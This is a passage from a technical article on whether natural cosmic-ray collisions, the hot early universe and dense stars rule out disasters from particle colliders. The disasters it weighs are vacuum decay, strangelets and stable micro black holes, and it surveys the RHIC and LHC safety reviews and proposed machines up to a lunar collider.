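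Mack and McNees (2018), in *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes*, reconstruct Hut and Rees's original estimate and obtain 8 × 10⁵, which Hut and Rees quoted as 10⁵. Hut and Rees used a density of about 10⁻²³ per cubic metre, close to the value above. Most of the difference from Strumia's estimate comes from their cross section of 10⁻⁵² square metres, which is 26 times Strumia's. Both cross sections are order-of-magnitude guesses based on the quantum wavelength of a particle with that energy.

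Better data on the flux lower the count. The 1983 estimate assumed that the spectrum continued smoothly past 10²⁰ eV, but Auger has since measured a steep fall. With Auger's spectrum and the larger cross section, Mack and McNees find only a few thousand collisions. The smaller cross section would reduce that to around a hundred. Strumia's more exact formula for the past light cone in an expanding universe gives about a seventh of the volume of the simple product VT, which would leave ten or twenty. But Mack and McNees point out that the sources were probably more active several billion years ago, so today's flux may understate the past flux. The number of collisions at 10¹¹ GeV could reasonably be anywhere from about ten to several hundred thousand.

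### How quickly the count falls

With Strumia's flux, n falls as the square of the energy. N falls as the sixth power, because n² contributes four powers and the cross section two. Strumia's printed formula has N rising as the sixth power, but his inputs give a falling one. The table extends the estimate of 14,000 to other energies. It takes √s to be about equal to the energy of each ray, since two rays of equal energy reach twice that value head-on and at least that value for three-quarters of randomly chosen directions.

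| √s | Energy of each ray | Expected collisions in the past light cone |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ GeV | 10¹⁸ eV | 10¹⁶ |
| 10¹⁰ GeV (Higgs instability scale) | 10¹⁹ eV | 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹¹ GeV | 10²⁰ eV | 14,000 |
| 5 × 10¹¹ GeV | 5 × 10²⁰ eV | 1 |
| 3 × 10¹² GeV (energy of the critical Higgs bubble) | 3 × 10²¹ eV | 0.00002 |

The expected number of collisions drops to one at about 5 × 10¹¹ GeV. This estimate is optimistic because it requires rays more energetic than any yet detected and ignores the measured cut-off. When Strumia uses the precise spectrum and assumes the rays are spread evenly through space, he finds a maximum collision energy around the cut-off, close to 10¹¹ GeV. On the best-fit measurements, collisions in open space have therefore exceeded the Higgs instability scale many times without reaching the energy of a critical bubble.

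Even where nature has made collisions, a short record gives only a weak bound. With 14,000 harmless collisions, the rule of 3/n limits the chance of disaster to about 2 in 10,000 per collision. Theories of vacuum decay usually express that chance as e^(−F), where F measures how strongly the barrier suppresses the event, so 14,000 collisions exclude only an F below about 8. Cosmic rays striking ordinary protons give a much longer record at lower energies. *Can Cosmic Ray Catalysed Vacuum Decay Dominate Over Tunnelling?* calculates that such collisions would already have destroyed a vacuum whose F at the critical energy was below about 130. Cosmic rays could not have made enough collisions to rule out theories that predict a much larger F, as Strumia's does for the Higgs field.

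### If the rays are nuclei

If most of the rays are heavy nuclei, as Auger's data indicate, the count at 10¹⁰ GeV falls roughly a hundredfold or more, and the count at 10¹¹ GeV could fall to zero. If every ray were an iron nucleus, each nucleus would need 2.8 × 10²¹ eV for a pair of nucleons to reach 10¹¹ GeV, even head-on. That is about nine times the energy of the 1991 event. The spectrum does not continue that far, so the realistic count is zero. Even if it did, the nuclei would be 56² times rarer than protons with the same energy per nucleon. Collisions between nuclei would then be 56⁴ times rarer, but each would involve 56² pairs of nucleons, so the 14,000 collisions would become about four. Two iron nuclei, each with the energy of the 1991 event, would give each pair of nucleons 1.1 × 10¹⁰ GeV, barely above the Higgs instability scale. Nitrogen nuclei would give 4.6 × 10¹⁰ GeV.

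Even so, a minority of protons is enough for millions of proton-proton collisions at the Higgs scale. In Suliga and Farrar's fit, protons carry 5 to 10 percent of the cosmic-ray energy above 10¹⁹ eV. Proton-proton collisions would then make up 0.25 to 1 percent of the total, or roughly 5 to 20 million at 10¹⁰ GeV after correcting for the light cone's volume. In the same fit, the proton spectrum falls off near 1.2 × 10¹⁹ eV, which would be too low for collisions at 10¹¹ GeV. The claim that nature has tested 10¹¹ GeV therefore depends on protons near 10²⁰ eV, which the Telescope Array's data allow and Auger's disfavour.

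### Crowding at the sources

All these counts assume that cosmic rays fill space evenly. They must be denser where nature accelerates them, and because the collision rate depends on the square of the density, a few crowded places can contribute more collisions than all the space between. Strumia calls the resulting multiplier a boost factor. This clustering factor is the average of n² divided by the square of the average of n, and he estimates it as

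B ≈ (1/Nₛ) × (τₛT/Tₛ²) × (R/Rₛ)³.

Here R and T are the size and age of the universe, Nₛ is the number of sources in our past light cone, Rₛ is the size of each source, Tₛ is how long it stays active, and τₛ is how long a ray remains inside it. Small, short-lived sources give large factors because they concentrate the same rays in less space and time. His results vary widely with the choice of source.

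| Where acceleration happens | Size of region | Number of sources | Active for | Clustering factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy-sized region around an active black hole | 3 million light years | 10¹¹ | 100,000 years | 10⁶ |
| Close to the black hole | 1,000 light-seconds | 10¹¹ | 100,000 years | 10²⁸ |
| Active black hole, in bursts as it swallows stars | not specified | not specified | brief events | 10³⁵ |
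| Magnetar, over the life of its magnetic field | 10 km | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 years | 10³⁸ |
| Magnetar, just after the star collapses | 10 km | 10¹⁹ | 10 seconds | 10⁵⁹ |

The range is so wide because nobody has identified the sources. The largest region in the table is 3 × 10¹⁸ times as wide as the smallest, and the formula cubes that ratio. It also divides by the square of the active time, which varies from seconds to a hundred thousand years. If several kinds of source contribute similar numbers of rays, the most crowded kind determines the total.

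The top of the range implies too much energy. For magnetars that act within seconds, Strumia estimates that the density of rays at the source is up to 10⁶⁰ times the average in space. His flux implies an average of about 7 × 10⁻²² rays above 10¹⁹ eV per cubic metre. At 10⁶⁰ times that density, a cube 10 kilometres on a side would hold 7 × 10⁵⁰ rays, with a total energy of about 10⁵¹ joules. Turning the whole mass of the Sun into energy would yield less than 2 × 10⁴⁷ joules.

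The excess arises because the formula divides all the rays now in space among the few sources active at any one moment, although many generations of sources have contributed to them. If each of the 10¹⁹ magnetars instead supplies an equal share over ten seconds, and each ray stays for as long as light takes to cross 10 kilometres, the clustering factor is about 3 × 10¹⁹. The same correction removes almost all the gain from galaxy-sized regions. The correction may be too large, because rays that lose their energy before they escape would add to the crowding but not to the flux at Earth. Still, a factor of 10²⁰, which Strumia uses as a "modest" example, is a more credible upper figure than 10⁵⁹.

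Crowding increases the number of collisions but not the energy of the rays. If N fell as the sixth power of energy at all energies, 10²⁰ times as many collisions would extend the natural record about 2,000-fold, to 10¹⁵ GeV. That would require rays of around 10²⁴ eV, but Lacki estimates that astronomical objects can reach only about 10²¹ eV. Two protons at that limit would collide head-on at 2 × 10¹² GeV, slightly less than the energy of the critical Higgs bubble. Strumia's most favourable case, in which rays near their sources have no GZK cut-off, also comes with the caution that the acceleration mechanism should impose its own limit.

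The most crowded places are also poor accelerators, because synchrotron losses there keep circling protons far below 10²⁰ eV. Only particles moving nearly along the magnetic field lines could reach higher energies, and those tend to travel in the same direction. This lowers their collision energy, because √s for two particles of energy E is 2E sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between their paths. Two rays of 10²⁰ eV that cross at one degree have less than a hundredth of the √s of a head-on collision. Strumia expects the geometry to favour energetic collisions, because magnetic fields channel incoming particles towards the jets leaving a source's poles, but nobody can say how many meet head-on without knowing the source.

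Crowding therefore strengthens the record between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GeV, where it was already fairly good, and may extend it to around 10¹² GeV, but it adds nothing near the Planck energy.

### The hot early universe

The early universe may have tested the vacuum much more thoroughly than cosmic rays have. In the standard account, hot plasma filled all of space soon after the universe began and cooled as space expanded. If the plasma ever reached about 10²³ degrees, or 10¹⁰ GeV in the energy units physicists use for such temperatures, every cubic metre contained around 10⁷⁸ particles, and collisions at the Higgs instability scale were happening throughout space.

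Direct evidence of how hot the early universe was reaches only a few MeV. It comes from neutrinos, which interact so weakly that matter produces them efficiently only above about 1 MeV. If the last heating of the universe had been too cool, too few neutrinos would have formed. This would have changed how fast space expanded and how readily neutrons turned into protons, and therefore how much helium and deuterium formed in the first minutes. *Current constraints on cosmological scenarios with very low reheating temperatures* (Barbieri, Brinckmann and colleagues, 2025) combines the measured abundances with maps of the cosmic microwave background and galaxy surveys, and finds at 95 percent confidence that the universe was once hotter than 5.96 MeV.

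Other lower limits vary with the model assumed, so *Freeze-in and ultra-relativistic freeze-out during general reheating scenarios* (2026) adopts a conservative 4 MeV. *Big Bang Nucleosynthesis Constraint on B-mesogenesis* (2026) derives about 9.5 MeV for one theory of why the universe contains more matter than antimatter. That theory also requires the last heating to have stayed below about 140 MeV, so physicists are still studying cosmic histories in which this heating was quite mild.

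Above about 10 MeV, the neutrinos reach full equilibrium with the plasma, so the data of Barbieri and colleagues can no longer distinguish between starting temperatures. The Higgs instability scale is a trillion times higher. Cosmologists usually assume that the universe was once very hot, but they base this on theories of its first moments, not on any surviving trace of such temperatures. The temperatures observed directly involve collisions far less energetic than the LHC's.

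Even a very hot early universe would have tested the vacuum differently from a collider, because heat also changes the Higgs field's energy landscape. The surrounding particles give the field an additional mass that grows with temperature, so moving it away from zero takes more energy and the barrier to vacuum decay rises. This explains how an unstable vacuum could have survived temperatures above the energy of the critical bubble, a puzzle set out in *A Review of the Instability of Hot Electroweak Theory*. *Cosmological implications of the Higgs mass measurement* (2007) compares the rise in the barrier with the extra thermal energy available to cross it. It finds that for some masses of the Higgs particle and the top quark, the vacuum's survival would set an upper limit on the early temperature.

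With the masses since measured, the stabilizing effect is larger. *Cosmological Aspects of Higgs Vacuum Metastability* (2018) finds that the central values set no limit on how hot the universe could have been, although a heavier top quark would. In Strumia's formula for the thermal case, the chance of decay is suppressed by a factor of roughly e^(−500) for typical values of the Higgs field's self-interaction. The hot early universe is therefore compatible with a metastable vacuum and is only weak evidence against one. It also provides little evidence about collisions in cold, empty space, where no plasma raises the barrier.

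The stage before the plasma settled into equilibrium might resemble a collider more closely. *Electroweak Vacuum Metastability and Low-scale Inflation* (2017) notes that the vacuum is long-lived once everything has reached a common temperature, but that few studies cover the period just before. If Higgs particles were unusually abundant or energetic then, decay could have been more likely. The vacuum's survival would be informative if physicists knew what happened in that period, but that depends on how the universe was first heated, which is unknown. Inflation, the rapid expansion that probably came earlier, raises a similar problem because nobody has measured its energy. Mack and McNees observe that if inflation happened at a very high energy, its fluctuations should already have destroyed a metastable vacuum, so our survival would point to undiscovered physics that stabilizes it.

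### Whether survival is evidence

Every count so far relies on our survival, which could be misleading evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom show in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that even if vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still look back on billions of years of survival.

For hazards that destroy one body at a time, the remedy is to look at bodies whose loss would not have harmed us. None of the solar system's other planets has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter. We would know if one had, because we could still detect its gravity. Astronomers also see stars more than ten billion years old and planets passing in front of distant stars. This method does not work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would travel at nearly the speed of light and reach us almost together with the light from whatever it had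 destroyed.

Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's age instead. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, fairly late among habitable planets. Suppose that bubbles destroy a given region at a constant rate, once in a time τ on average. The chance that the region lasts until a time t is e^(−t/τ), so if f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form, the planets on which observers find themselves have formation dates distributed as

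f(t) × e^(−t/τ).

If τ were short, few regions would last long enough for planets to form late, so observers would rarely find themselves on a planet that formed as late as ours. Tegmark and Bostrom use simulations of planet formation to conclude that τ exceeds 2.5 billion years at 95 percent confidence and 1.1 billion years at 99.9 percent.

Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this reasoning is wrong because most catastrophes can destroy a planet only after it forms. An asteroid cannot hit a planet that does not exist yet, and a strangelet is unlikely to stay in the area for billions of years until one forms. Early and late planets then have the same chance of surviving long enough to produce observers, so the Earth's formation date gives no information about the danger. The factor e^(−t/τ) is justified only for a catastrophe that can also ruin a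 place before its planets form.

No new planet could form inside a vacuum-decay bubble, so the argument survives Kent's main objection in the case of vacuum decay. The objection removes the argument for most other hazards, but those do not need it because other planets and stars already provide evidence about them. The argument still relies on a single planet, an uncertain history of planet formation and the assumption that the Earth is a typical home for observers. Tegmark and Bostrom expect better data to change the result by a factor of order one. They also report a suggestion by Jordi Miralda-Escudé that would strengthen it. Because the volume of a past light cone grows as the fourth power of time, the chance of survival would fall more sharply than they assumed, making late observers even rarer.

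Correcting for selection loosens the limit only a little at energies where natural collisions have already occurred. Spread evenly over ten billion years, 14,000 collisions at 10¹¹ GeV are 1,400 every billion years. If they cause at most one decay in 2.5 billion years, the chance of decay per collision is below about 3 in 10,000. The simple rule, which treats our survival as ordinary data, gives a limit of 2 in 10,000.

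To apply the result to accelerators, Tegmark and Bostrom took from the Brookhaven review a figure that nature causes such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, and so put the annual risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹². Kent replies that under sufficiently conservative assumptions the review supports a factor of only ten. He also disputes that 10⁻¹² is reassuringly small when the loss would include all future generations. Any such factor holds only if nature makes equivalent collisions more often than the machine does. Tegmark and Bostrom state this condition themselves, excluding disasters that become possible only with new technology. On present evidence, disasters caused by a 10¹³ GeV collider would be in that category, since the Earth's formation date can limit the danger only from collisions that nature makes.

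## Earlier safety reviews: where cosmic rays did not match the collider

Even ordinary colliders have not had an exact match in nature. Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was built to collide gold nuclei, and nobody had measured gold in cosmic rays at the corresponding energies. The products of LHC collisions would tend to move more slowly than those of cosmic-ray collisions, so they might stay inside the Earth. In each case physicists looked for a place in nature where the missing condition occurred, and they relied on theory for whatever they could not find there.

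### Gold beams and iron cosmic rays

RHIC collides two beams of gold nuclei head-on, each with an energy of 100 GeV per nucleon. A cosmic ray striking a nucleus at rest needs about 20 TeV per nucleon to match the energy of that collision. When Jaffe and his colleagues wrote *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, measurements of iron in cosmic rays extended to about 2 TeV per nucleon, and those of heavier nuclei only to about 10 GeV. They extrapolated to higher energies. All the elements measured became scarcer with energy at about the same rate, and their proportions roughly matched those in the solar system. On that basis, nuclei about as heavy as gold should be 100,000 times rarer than iron.

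Two gold nuclei colliding at RHIC have a total energy of about 40 TeV, more than any earlier machine had reached. The review argues that energy must be concentrated in a very small volume to trigger anything new, so total energy, which is far higher when a batter hits a baseball, is the wrong measure of danger. A better measure is the energy at which individual quarks and gluons collide, and by that measure two earlier colliders, Fermilab's Tevatron and CERN's LEP, had already exceeded RHIC. But the high energy density at RHIC fills a larger region than in a proton collision, because hundreds of quarks collide at once when two gold nuclei meet head-on. That could conceivably matter for vacuum decay, because a bubble must be both wide enough and energetic enough to grow.

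Nobody knew whether protons or heavy nuclei would be more likely to disturb the vacuum. In *Is It Safe to Disturb the Vacuum?* (1984), Hut therefore extended the count he had made with Rees to heavy nuclei. The RHIC review updates the number of past collisions between nuclei of the same element to

N ≈ 10⁴⁷ × a² × (56/A)^2.7 × (100 GeV/E)^3.4.

Here a is the element's abundance in cosmic rays relative to iron, A is the number of nucleons in its nucleus, and E is the energy per nucleon. The abundance is squared because both colliding nuclei must be of that element. For iron at RHIC's energy, the count is 10⁴⁷. RHIC's physicists expected about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of the machine causing vacuum decay is at most about 2 × 10¹¹/10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

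This bound treats iron as equivalent to gold. For gold itself, the extrapolated abundance lowers the count by a factor of 10¹⁰, and the review gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻²⁶. That figure omits the formula's factor for nuclear mass, which would raise it to about 6 × 10⁻²⁵. The margin would still be ample if the extrapolation were wrong by many orders of magnitude, because a vacuum bubble can reach us from anywhere in our past light cone, however fast the nuclei that made it were moving.

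### Strangelets and the Moon

A strangelet is dangerous only if it comes to rest in matter, so its speed on leaving the collision is crucial. The RHIC review lists four other conditions for a disaster: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, lumps small enough for a collider to make would have to last at least 10⁻⁷ seconds, a collision would have to produce such a lump, and the most stable form of strange matter would have to be negatively charged. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and behave like an unusually heavy atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, become positive, and then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus.

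In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) calculated that a strangelet that reached 0.3 billionths of a gram would sink to the centre of the Earth. Above 1.5 billionths of a gram, it would be larger than an atom and could keep growing whatever the sign of its charge. It might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

The Earth's survival is poor evidence that collisions between heavy nuclei can't turn a planet into strange matter, because cosmic rays mostly hit the light nuclei of the air. The Moon is better evidence because it has no atmosphere and its soil is rich in iron. Cosmic-ray iron has been striking lunar iron for about five billion years without turning the Moon into strange matter.

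Most strangelets made on the Moon would break up before they stopped, because the incoming ray's momentum would drive them into other nuclei in the soil. The RHIC review assumed that a few would emerge slowly enough to survive. After comparing the losses on the Moon with those at RHIC, it divided the lunar count by a million. The table shows the results for two energies, the lower matching that of Brookhaven's older accelerator, the AGS.

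| Collision on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | Number after the discount | Bound on a disaster over RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, 10 GeV per nucleon | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, 20 TeV per nucleon | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, 10 GeV per nucleon | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron, 20 TeV per nucleon | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

The bound gets weaker as the natural collision becomes more like RHIC's. The closest match, in the last row, gives no bound, and the Moon has too little gold to test gold on gold. Jaffe and his colleagues relied mainly on the first row because they thought iron was heavy enough to stand in for gold, and because theory suggested that strangelets would form more easily at lower energies.

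Dar and colleagues set the lunar argument aside by making worst-case assumptions. They assumed that strangelets form only when nuclei as heavy as lead or gold collide, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only nearly at rest relative to the collision as a whole. At RHIC, where the two beams have equal and opposite momenta, such a strangelet would drift slowly into the surrounding equipment. Below about a tenth of the speed of light, it would have a fair chance of surviving its collisions with nuclei there. On the Moon, the same strangelet would move at nearly the speed of light, with about a hundred times its rest energy, and collisions would almost certainly break it up. Dar and colleagues did not think strangelets would form this way, but they could not rule it out from the lunar record.

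### Slow strangelets between the stars

Head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space are the closest natural equivalent to a two-beam collider. Dar and colleagues counted only pairs of heavy nuclei with nearly equal energies and nearly opposite directions, so that anything produced at rest relative to the collision would also be slow relative to the galaxy. They let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet and reasoned as follows.

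1. Ten billion years of such collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. Magnetic fields would hold them near where they formed, and interstellar gas would bring them to rest.
2. A star like the Sun forms from gas that once filled about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it would contain about 10¹⁶p strangelets.
3. A contaminated star would turn into strange matter and release about a hundred times as much energy as the light and motion of a supernova.
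4. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae every thousand years. Astronomers could not have overlooked a new kind of explosion that added half as many again, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹.

At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, RHIC would have to run for 500 million years before it was likely to make one slow strangelet. The argument also holds if the conversion is slow. Even if each star took ten billion years to change, the changing stars together would still outshine the galaxy's ordinary stars unless p were below the same limit.

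Over RHIC's planned lifetime, this limit gives a risk of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸. It avoids the doubtful assumption about speed but assumes instead that a strangelet made in space survives the millions of years it takes to end up in a star. The RHIC review points out that a strangelet that lived only a little longer than 10⁻⁷ seconds would decay harmlessly in space, yet at RHIC it would have time to stop and start absorbing nuclei. The supernova rate could not be used to limit the risk from such short-lived strangelets.

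The lunar argument does not have this weakness, because a strangelet made on the Moon is already surrounded by matter. Both arguments fail only if strangelets are short-lived and form only at rest relative to the collision. No natural record excluded that combination, and the RHIC review states that observation alone gave no fully satisfactory limit.

The review gave theoretical reasons for confidence. Strangelets are cold and dense, while collision debris is extremely hot, so they are very unlikely to form in it. The review extrapolated from how often lower-energy collisions assemble light nuclei and estimated that a negative strangelet with the mass of 20 nucleons would appear once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. It also predicted that strangelets that decay by shedding nucleons would last less than about 10⁻⁸ seconds.

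RHIC's results later supported the lunar argument. Ellis and colleagues report that RHIC also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in mass, and that the particles produced fit the same thermal model as those from gold. The particles' velocities were spread at least as widely as the 1999 review had assumed. This is good evidence that iron can substitute for gold and that strangelets would not all form at rest. But the evidence came from running RHIC, so nobody could have used it to decide whether to switch RHIC on. Anyone building a collider far beyond any earlier one would have the same problem.

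### Black holes that pass through the Earth

For the LHC, the main mismatch between cosmic-ray and collider collisions was the speed of their products. Conventional gravity is far too weak for the LHC to make black holes, but some theories add extra dimensions of space in which gravity becomes strong at a few TeV. Even then, a black hole should evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds through Hawking radiation, a quantum process that makes black holes lose mass. Independently of Hawking's calculation, quantum mechanics also suggests that a heavy object formed from two quarks can decay back into light particles. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined what would happen if both expectations were wrong and the black holes were stable.

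Counting cosmic-ray collisions with the Sun does not by itself show that collider collisions are safe, because the products might pass straight through the Sun. Taylor (2008), in *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at √s≥14 TeV with LHC luminosity*, answers this objection for charged particles. A particle with a single unit of charge would lose about 5 × 10¹⁷ eV to the Sun's electrons while crossing it, so a particle made by a cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ eV would stop inside.

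Most black holes would start out charged, because they would form from charged quarks. Giddings and Mangano find that the Earth can stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV and that the Sun can stop those well above 100 TeV. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore good evidence that charged black holes are safe.

Neutral black holes are much harder to stop than charged ones. A charged black hole might become neutral by the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of charged particles out of empty space. This mechanism rests on quantum principles like those behind Hawking radiation, and no known theory includes it without Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano still considered black holes that become neutral but do not evaporate. A neutral black hole interacts with matter only through gravity, so it slows down only when it swallows a particle or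 deflects one that passes very close. The table gives Giddings and Mangano's rough stopping distances if gravity becomes strong at 1 TeV. The distances are much longer if it becomes strong only at a higher energy.

| Body | Rough stopping distance | Diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 3 million km | 12,700 km |
| White dwarf | 1.5 km | about 11,000 km |
| Neutron star | less than 0.1 mm | about 20 km |

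The Earth is far too thin to stop a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray, and the Sun could not stop one either. Most neutral black holes made at the LHC would also escape the Earth, because the colliding quarks' momenta rarely balance exactly. But a small fraction would stay because they would move more slowly than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres a second. Cosmic rays may never have left a neutral black hole inside the Earth, so the planet's survival is not evidence that one would be harmless.

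How fast a trapped black hole would grow depends on the number of dimensions of space and time. Giddings and Mangano find that with seven or more, it would take more than about six billion years to threaten the Earth, which is longer than the Sun has left. With six, or with five in a specially distorted arrangement, growth might take only a few hundred thousand years, so only these cases required evidence from denser bodies.

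### Choosing the right stars

Neutron stars are the best at stopping black holes, but their magnetic fields shield them from the cosmic rays that would make those black holes. Charged particles lose energy to synchrotron radiation in the field, so the highest energy with which they can reach the surface falls as the square of the field strength. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, give this maximum as about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ eV for a proton approaching at right angles to the magnetic axis of a neutron star with a field of 10⁸ gauss. That is less than twice the 10¹⁷ eV needed to match the LHC. The weakest field astronomers had measured on a neutron star was 7 × 10⁷ gauss. In a field of 10¹² gauss, their formula allows only about 2 × 10⁹ eV.

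A white dwarf packs roughly the Sun's mass into a body the size of the Earth, and some have much weaker magnetic fields than neutron stars. Giddings and Mangano looked for white dwarfs with at least the Sun's mass, a field of no more than a few hundred thousand gauss and an age of about 100 million years or more. With six dimensions, a 14 TeV black hole stops after crossing at most 6.5 × 10¹⁵ grams of matter per square centimetre. A white dwarf with the Sun's mass has twice that along its diameter.

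The argument also requires that the stars have received enough cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano considered the unfavourable case where every cosmic ray is an iron nucleus. Collisions on a white dwarf would still produce about 20,000 black holes of 14 TeV or more every million years, and about a tenth of them would enter steeply enough to stop. One trapped black hole would consume the star within a few thousand years if there are six dimensions, or within about 80 million years if there are seven.

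Several known white dwarfs meet the requirements. WD0346-011, for example, has 1.25 times the Sun's mass, a field below 120,000 gauss and an age of about 100 million years. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, this star should have trapped tens of thousands of them, but it still exists.

This closes the gap for the LHC, but the argument depends on theory as well as the star's survival. Theory is needed to estimate how often black holes form, how far they travel before stopping and how fast they grow. Giddings and Mangano chose pessimistic assumptions for all three. The growth estimates are fairly secure because they depend mainly on gravity at distances much larger than the black hole, where the behaviour of matter is well understood. The stopping calculation relies on more assumptions about how a tiny black hole swallows quarks.

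The interstellar argument used for strangelets would not have worked for neutral black holes. Giddings and Mangano note that those made by cosmic rays colliding in space would leave the galaxy, because neither magnetic fields nor collisions with gas and stars could hold them.

### What happens at higher energies

Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the analysis for a 100 TeV collider. Stable charged black holes remain excluded, because a white dwarf stops them all. The exclusion holds even if only about one in 70,000 cosmic rays at the relevant energies is a proton, and the actual fraction is certainly higher.

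Neutral black holes are excluded only if gravity becomes strong below 7.3 TeV, but the collider might make them even if that threshold were as high as about 14 TeV. Better knowledge of cosmic rays would hardly raise the 7.3 TeV limit. Even if every ray were a proton, it would rise only to 7.4 TeV, because heavier black holes pass through the white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano had already found that, with six dimensions, stopping a 14 TeV black hole takes ten times as much matter as stopping a 7 TeV one.

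A neutron star has more than 2,000 times the stopping power of a heavy white dwarf. Its magnetic field affects charged cosmic rays, but it would not affect neutral black holes that those rays had made elsewhere, for instance in the thin gas between galaxies. Sokolov and Pshirkov find that this route covers values only up to 4.1 TeV if a tenth of the rays are protons, and 5.4 TeV if all of them are. Neutrinos could strike the star directly, since magnetic fields do not deflect them, but nobody had measured a neutrino flux above 10¹⁷ eV when the paper was written. Even if stable neutral black holes existed, the gap would not mean imminent danger, because by the paper's formulas a black hole in the unexcluded range would need at least two million years to consume the Earth.

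The interstellar limit on strangelets also weakens quickly as beam energy rises, because suitable pairs of cosmic rays become rarer. Dar and colleagues find that it weakens as the 3.2 power of the beam energy, which makes the safety margin for the LHC's lead beams about 50,000 times smaller than RHIC's. Ellis and colleagues expect at most about 10¹¹ lead collisions, for which the worst-case bound on the probability is about 5 in 10,000. At ten times the LHC's beam energy, the bound would be close to one and useless.

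The theoretical case against strangelets gets stronger at the same time, because more energetic collisions are at least as hot and spread the available nucleons more thinly. Ellis and colleagues estimate a chance of about 10⁻¹³ that the heat of the LHC's lead collisions will ever form even one ordinary nucleus of ten nucleons. The safety argument for a much larger machine would therefore depend almost entirely on this theory.

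The arguments based on the Moon, the Sun and dense stars use stationary targets, so they cover collisions only up to 775 TeV. Collisions between cosmic rays in space reach about 10¹¹ GeV, but most of what they might make would leave no record. A vacuum bubble would be obvious, and charged, long-lived particles might collect in stars. A stable neutral particle would escape unnoticed, but a slow one made by a collider could be dangerous. Between 775 TeV and about 10¹¹ GeV, cosmic-ray collisions therefore test whether the vacuum is stable, but not whether slow neutral products are safe.

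The earlier reviews dismissed some dangers only because the colliders' energies were too low to produce them. The RHIC review measures the strength of quantum gravity in a collision by GE²/ħc⁵, where G is Newton's constant and E is the collision energy. This quantity is about 10⁻³⁴ at RHIC, and the review calls values near one "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. It grows as the square of the energy and reaches one at the Planck energy.

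Ellis and colleagues also discuss magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, which might break up protons and release energy as they moved through matter. If cosmic rays can make light monopoles, some would have stopped in the Earth long ago. But in the theories that predict proton breakup, monopoles have a mass of at least 10¹⁵ GeV, far beyond the LHC's reach and about 10,000 times the energy of the most energetic collisions that cosmic rays are known to make.

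## Accelerator theory: what energies a machine the size of a solar system could reach

Accelerators use electric fields to give particles energy and magnetic fields to steer them. A straight accelerator with today's electric fields would exceed 10¹¹ GeV, the energy of the most violent cosmic-ray collisions in space, if it were about seven times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A ring that enclosed every planet's orbit would have trouble reaching the same energy, because particles radiate away energy when their paths curve. Reaching the Planck energy would require either a machine many light years long or fields far stronger than any material could withstand.

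### Proposed colliders

The energy of a proton ring is proportional to its radius and to the strength of its magnets. Zimmermann (2018), in *Future Colliders for Particle Physics*, explains that CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider would reach almost ten times the LHC's energy with a ring about four times as large and magnets about twice as strong. China's proposed Super Proton-Proton Collider would reach 75 TeV with 12-tesla magnets and 150 TeV with 24-tesla ones. An older study, *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale*, sketched a series of machines ending at 1,000 TeV. Counted in powers of ten, even that series would have covered little more than a fifth of the gap between the colliders of its time and the Planck energy.

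Beacham and Zimmermann (2021), in *A very high energy hadron collider on the Moon*, describe a ring around the Moon, 11,000 kilometres in circumference. It would need about 550,000 magnets and, with a field of 20 tesla, would reach 14,000 TeV, a thousand times the LHC's energy. A tunnel tens or hundreds of metres down would protect it from meteoroids and the Moon's extreme temperatures. They think construction might start late this century at the earliest. They regard 20-tesla magnets as inevitable within a few decades but call the power supply, a belt of solar panels around the lunar equator, highly speculative.

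The table gives the energy a cosmic-ray proton would need to match each machine by striking a proton at rest.

| Machine | Circumference | √s | Matching cosmic-ray proton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Circular Collider | about 100 km | up to 100 TeV | 5 × 10¹⁸ eV |
| Super Proton-Proton Collider, upgraded | 100 km | 150 TeV | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ eV |
| Collider in the Sea, floating in the Gulf of Mexico | 1,900 km | 500 TeV | 1.3 × 10²⁰ eV |
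| Lunar collider | 11,000 km | 14,000 TeV | 10²³ eV |

The most energetic cosmic ray on record had an energy of 3.2 × 10²⁰ eV, which corresponds to a 775 TeV collision with a stationary target, so cosmic rays may have matched the first three machines. For the Collider in the Sea, this requires some of the rays above 10²⁰ eV to be protons. The lunar collider's collision energy would be 18 times that record and ten times what a proton at Lacki's natural limit of 10²¹ eV could reach with a stationary target. Collisions between cosmic rays in space have tested the stability of the vacuum at the lunar collider's energy, but not the safety of slow, neutral products.

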